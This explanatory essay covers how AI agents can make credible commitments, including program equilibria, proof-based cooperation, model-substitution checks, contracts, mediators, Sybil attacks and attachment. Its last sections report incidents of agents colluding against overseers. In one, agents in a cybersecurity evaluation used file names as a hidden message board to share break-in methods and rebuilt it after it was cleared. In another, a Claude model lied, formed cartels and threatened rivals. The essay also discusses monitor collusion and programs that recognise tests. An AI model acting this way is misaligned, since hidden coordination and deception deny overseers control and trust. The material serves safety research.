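Shi and colleagues found that language-model agents often don't do what they announce, so designers who want reliable promises need some way to bind an agent to them. The agent must also be able to do what it promised. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes promises that an agent's deployment gives it no means of keeping, such as a promise to check back tomorrow when nothing will start the agent running again. A penalty can discourage such promises but can't give the agent the means to keep them.

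### Agents that read each other's code

A program's partner can read its code before deciding whether to trust it. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. This program sustains cooperation even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma:

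```
if partner_code == my_code:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Suppose a program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and earns 0 at most. The program is both the promise and the move, so a player can't promise to cooperate and then defect. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the idea goes back at least to 1984.

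Exact matching is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that cooperation would end if somebody added a comment to one copy, although comments don't affect what a program does. If two honest developers wrote the same rule slightly differently, their programs would defect on each other.

One alternative is for a program to simulate its partner. In an example from *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its partner and copies the simulated move. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain until one cooperates outright, and every earlier program in the chain then copies that move. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average, and a partner that always defects earns only 0.25 against such a program. With three players,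 each program has to simulate two others, so the simulations can multiply faster than they end.

A program can also look for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that such programs can cooperate with each other even when their code differs, and that they never cooperate with a defector. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches all proofs up to a certain length.

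Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which implies that if you can prove "a proof of X would make X true", you can prove X. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of X existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. X is therefore provable, and with a long enough search both programs find the proof and cooperate.

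A more trusting default does worse. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its partner will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of it prove that they will defect, and then do so. Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program's code produces the other program, so the two must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects while CupodBot cooperates and loses 1.

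Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations drawn from eight simple programs, in which the more successful programs spread. The outcomes of a few pairings depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. Every population ended in full cooperation under one assumption about the answer, and 95.9 per cent did under the opposite assumption.

Some of the programs tested had only partial information about their partners. In one case, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80 per cent sure of facing a partner it would cooperate with. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the partner's identity, every program defected. At 48 per cent, every population reached full cooperation. Programs that needed only 50 per cent confidence could cooperate once the information removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty, while those that needed certainty required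 complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the programs included, but the results suggest that a small loss of transparency can end cooperation abruptly.

Language models can write and read programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88 per cent of the time, and about 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with random strings.

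Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running the model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other, and revise them over ten rounds. Some agents had instructions to deceive, including through misleading code. These agents exploited cooperative ones only moderately. But when the researchers calculated which types would spread, a population of deceptive agents was as stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a population of cooperative ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both. Readable code therefore limited deception but didn't eliminate it. After the first round, the programs mostly stopped examining their partners' code and relied on past behaviour instead.

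### Is the code shown the code that runs?

All of this fails if a player can show one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the partner observes, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside randomised choices) are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing a program doesn't solve this if the program can recognise the tests, because it can cooperate during tests and defect otherwise.

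Language models are especially hard to verify because providers usually run them on their own computers and keep the parameters secret. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined whether customers can tell when a provider has substituted a cheaper model. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed version of the same model. Accuracy stayed around 50 per cent, no better than guessing, although similar classifiers had distinguished unrelated models about 98 per cent of the time. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much, because a hidden instruction can make it give another model's name. A provider could also send suspected test questions to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

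*One Token Is Enough* (2026) presents a newer test, which compares a service's answers of one token (a word or part of a word) with those of a trusted copy of the model. The auditor draws new everyday questions each time, so the provider can't easily recognise them. But a trusted copy may not exist for a partner's private agent.

Other proposals would produce direct proof. Some processors have a sealed area that can certify what code it is running. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that cloud companies already offer such hardware, but none of the four model providers it examined, including OpenAI and Anthropic, offered this certification through their APIs. It estimates that they could within two or three years. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a mathematical proof that anybody could check on an ordinary computer without seeing the model's parameters. The proof would show that the provider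 has a valid record of the model producing the response, but not which machine ran the model.

Even a perfect proof of this sort would establish only which model produced a response. Anyone can read the four-line program above and see what it will do, but knowing a language model's parameters doesn't reveal whether it will keep a promise. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research on interpreting models' internal workings will eventually help.

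### Contracts and mediators

A contract changes what an agent gains by defecting, so the partner doesn't need to know how the agent makes decisions. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lets agents agree to automatic payments based on what each one does. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player always gains 1 by defecting, so making a defector pay a cooperating partner 1.5 is enough to prevent defection.

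Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent can propose any contract from a wide enough range and the others can veto it, self-interested agents will end up maximising their total payoff. But the proposer can keep the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than without a contract. The guarantee also fails if more than one agent can make proposals.

The experiments tested contracts in groups of two, four and eight agents that learned by trial and error to maximise their own rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of every size reached the best joint outcome, while agents that couldn't make contracts, or could only give each other gifts, did much worse. In a harder game called Cleanup, agents earned rewards by eating apples, which grew only if an agent cleaned a nearby river. The contract rewarded agents for each piece of waste they removed. Standard training worked poorly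 with four or eight agents, apparently because they had to choose contracts before learning how to act under them. Training them first on randomly chosen contracts solved this, and they then did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise all the agents' total reward.

The researchers designed the possible contracts by hand, and the simulator observed every action and made the payments, so no agent could hide a defection or refuse to pay. Outside a simulator, an agent paid for each piece of waste it removes might claim work it hadn't done, or dump waste to collect the payment for removing it. As in the model of agreements backed by compensation, how well a contract works depends on how good the evidence is of who broke it.

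A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates its decision. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If both delegate, each earns 3. If only one delegates, the other faces defection and earns at most 0, so delegating is never worse than not delegating. This works like the matching program, except that the mediator only has to know who delegated.

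In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these mechanisms using six language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. To choose a mediator or contract, each agent proposed one, the group voted, and the agents played under the winning proposal. In the table, 0 per cent is the payoff when everybody defects and 100 per cent is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common.

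| Mechanism | Average payoff, all models equally common | Average payoff after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of partners' past partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation. The differences in their results therefore come largely from how well the models used each mechanism. Mediators did worse than contracts at first because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even to the mediator the group had chosen. This gap disappeared after successful models spread through the population. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, so the near-perfect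 scores aren't guaranteed in other populations.

Contracts also let some models gain at the expense of others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 per cent, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An agent can therefore lose by accepting bad terms even if its partner keeps to them.

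In these tests, records of past moves were accurate and payments were automatic. The results show that language models can use commitment devices that work as described, but not what happens when a partner can falsify the record.

### Trial periods, exit costs and persistent identity

When agents can't enforce a contract, they could start with small tasks and put down a deposit that they lose by leaving early. The small tasks correspond to courtship in the pair-bond simulation, and the deposit corresponds to what a partner loses by divorcing. A cheat that kept changing partners would have to repeat the small tasks and lose a deposit each time.

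Copying weakens this protection. Suppose a trial lasts four rounds in which nobody earns anything. A cheat that completes the trial, exploits its partner for 5 and starts again earns an average of 1 a round, much less than the 3 a loyal agent earns in each round after its trial. But an operator could keep four spare copies in staggered trials with other partners, so that one copy finishes its trial each round. If each spare copy costs 0.1 a round to run, the operator earns 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 a round. A non-refundable fee of more than 1.6 for each new identity would remove the advantage over loyal agents.

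Honest newcomers would have to pay that fee too. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises earlier work by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, who showed that when people can easily replace their pseudonyms, others have to distrust newcomers, which wastes opportunities to cooperate. They proposed giving everybody one free pseudonym that they can't replace.

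Reputation has the same problem. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses an agent that can take the money entrusted to it, abandon its name and build a new one. If starting again is easy enough, the threat of a bad reputation may not stop it. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' tests would have made starting again easier, because they cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the last round than with agents that had no record. They might therefore have treated an agent better after it erased even a good record.

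An operator can also use many identities at once, which is called a Sybil attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent could pose as a well-reviewed business by registering many names that vouch for each other. It recommends linking every agent to a verified person or organisation, so others can see when several agents have the same owner. *SAGA* (2025) proposes a system in which only users can register agents, so a copy an agent makes of itself has the original's identity and permissions. If reputation were attached to that identity, the copies would share any penalty for cheating.

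*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that doesn't require proof of identity. It rates a seller by tracing payments outward from businesses the buyer already trusts, so fake customers are of little use unless they connect to that network. The study used records of 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million, and simulated attacks on the ratings shown to 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings was about 23 times harder than with a standard method based on similarity between users, and cost an attacker 20 per cent of what those buyers spent. This would deter only attackers who expected to steal less than the manipulation cost them.

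A permanent name is also not enough if its owner can change the agent behind it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists model swapping among the threats to agent identity systems. An operator could earn a good reputation with an honest model and then replace it with a dishonest one. Identity systems therefore need some of the same verification that agents need when they show each other their code.

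A cheat who obtains a copy of an honest agent can also try different frauds on it in private, restarting it after each failure, and then use a successful fraud on the original. Similarly, an agent that restarts without its records will treat a partner that cheated it as a stranger.

### Should an AI agent become attached?

A designer could give an agent something like the attachment in the pair-bond simulation, which helped agents tolerate mistakes that would otherwise have ended cooperation. Attachment also takes little memory, since the agent needs to store only a few numbers for each partner instead of a full history.

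Tewolde and colleagues' results give some indirect support for a short summary. Their models cooperated less when reputation records included more information about past partners, and the reputation systems worked better when the records covered fewer rounds. But record length made little difference when the same two agents kept playing together, which is where attachment would matter most. The direct evidence for attachment comes from simulated agents much simpler than language models.

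The main argument against attachment is that a partner who controls what an agent perceives also controls the agent's loyalty. AI agents are particularly vulnerable to this because much of what they know about a partner's work may come from the partner's own reports. In the earlier example, Ann's attachment tends to grow as long as she notices exploitation less than a quarter of the time. If Ben cheats on 30 per cent of tasks and hides it, Ann has to check more than five tasks in six to stop her attachment from growing.

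She could instead react more strongly to bad experiences. If exploitation lowered her attachment nine times as much as cooperation raised it, instead of three times, checking just over a third of the tasks would be enough. But her attachment to an honest partner would then stop growing if she misperceived one action in ten. An agent can avoid part of this conflict by forgiving an apparent failure, which may be a mistake, but responding severely when a check proves that a partner has falsified a report.

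Attachment could also make an agent too predictable. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that others can adapt to an inflexible cooperator and exploit it. A designer could reduce the damage by letting attachment affect how readily an agent forgives small losses, while keeping a fixed limit on the losses any partner can cause it.

### Threats and collusion

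The ability to make credible promises also helps agents make credible threats. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. If the data is worth $100,000 to a victim who sees an even chance of getting it back, paying up to $50,000 is worthwhile. A hacker who could prove that payment would release the data could demand nearly $100,000.

Agents may also rush to bind themselves before others do, which Hammond and colleagues call a commitment race. If two negotiators both commit to accepting no less than 70 per cent of a shared gain, they can't agree and both lose. Threats can be most credible when no human can intervene, which gives whoever makes them a reason to remove human control. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead or incapacitated. A false alarm in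 such a system could be catastrophic.

Human oversight doesn't always prevent such errors. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board, although its operators had a minute to override it. Hammond and colleagues propose limiting the situations in which AI agents can make binding commitments, and designing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change. They also favour building reputation systems, because an agent must sacrifice a lot to earn a reputation for carrying out threats that also harm itself.

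Cooperation between agents can be harmful when one AI system is used to monitor or criticise another, as in some safety methods. If both systems would gain by keeping quiet about each other's misconduct, but each is tempted to report the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which the designers want them to defect. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat the cooperation in their simulations as a model of collusion. The same transparency that lets trading partners trust each other could help a monitored agent collude with its monitor. Designers may therefore want to let people inspect both systems while restricting what the systems can learn about each other.

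Recent incidents suggest that agents can collude without a formal commitment device. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) reviews a case in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents used file names in an internal software system as a hidden message board, where they shared ways of breaking in. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. At least one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were taking part. According to Duclaux and colleagues, some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others.

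OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent contributed to this deference. Anderson cautions that many details are unclear, including how much safety training the agents had received. The case is still a warning about attachment, because an agent that readily trusts its peers may also follow them into misconduct. Anderson recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family, so that the same influence is less likely to affect both.

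Training agents to resist one another has its own risks. When Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, the model began to lie, form illegal cartels and threaten rivals in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this behaviour partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either.
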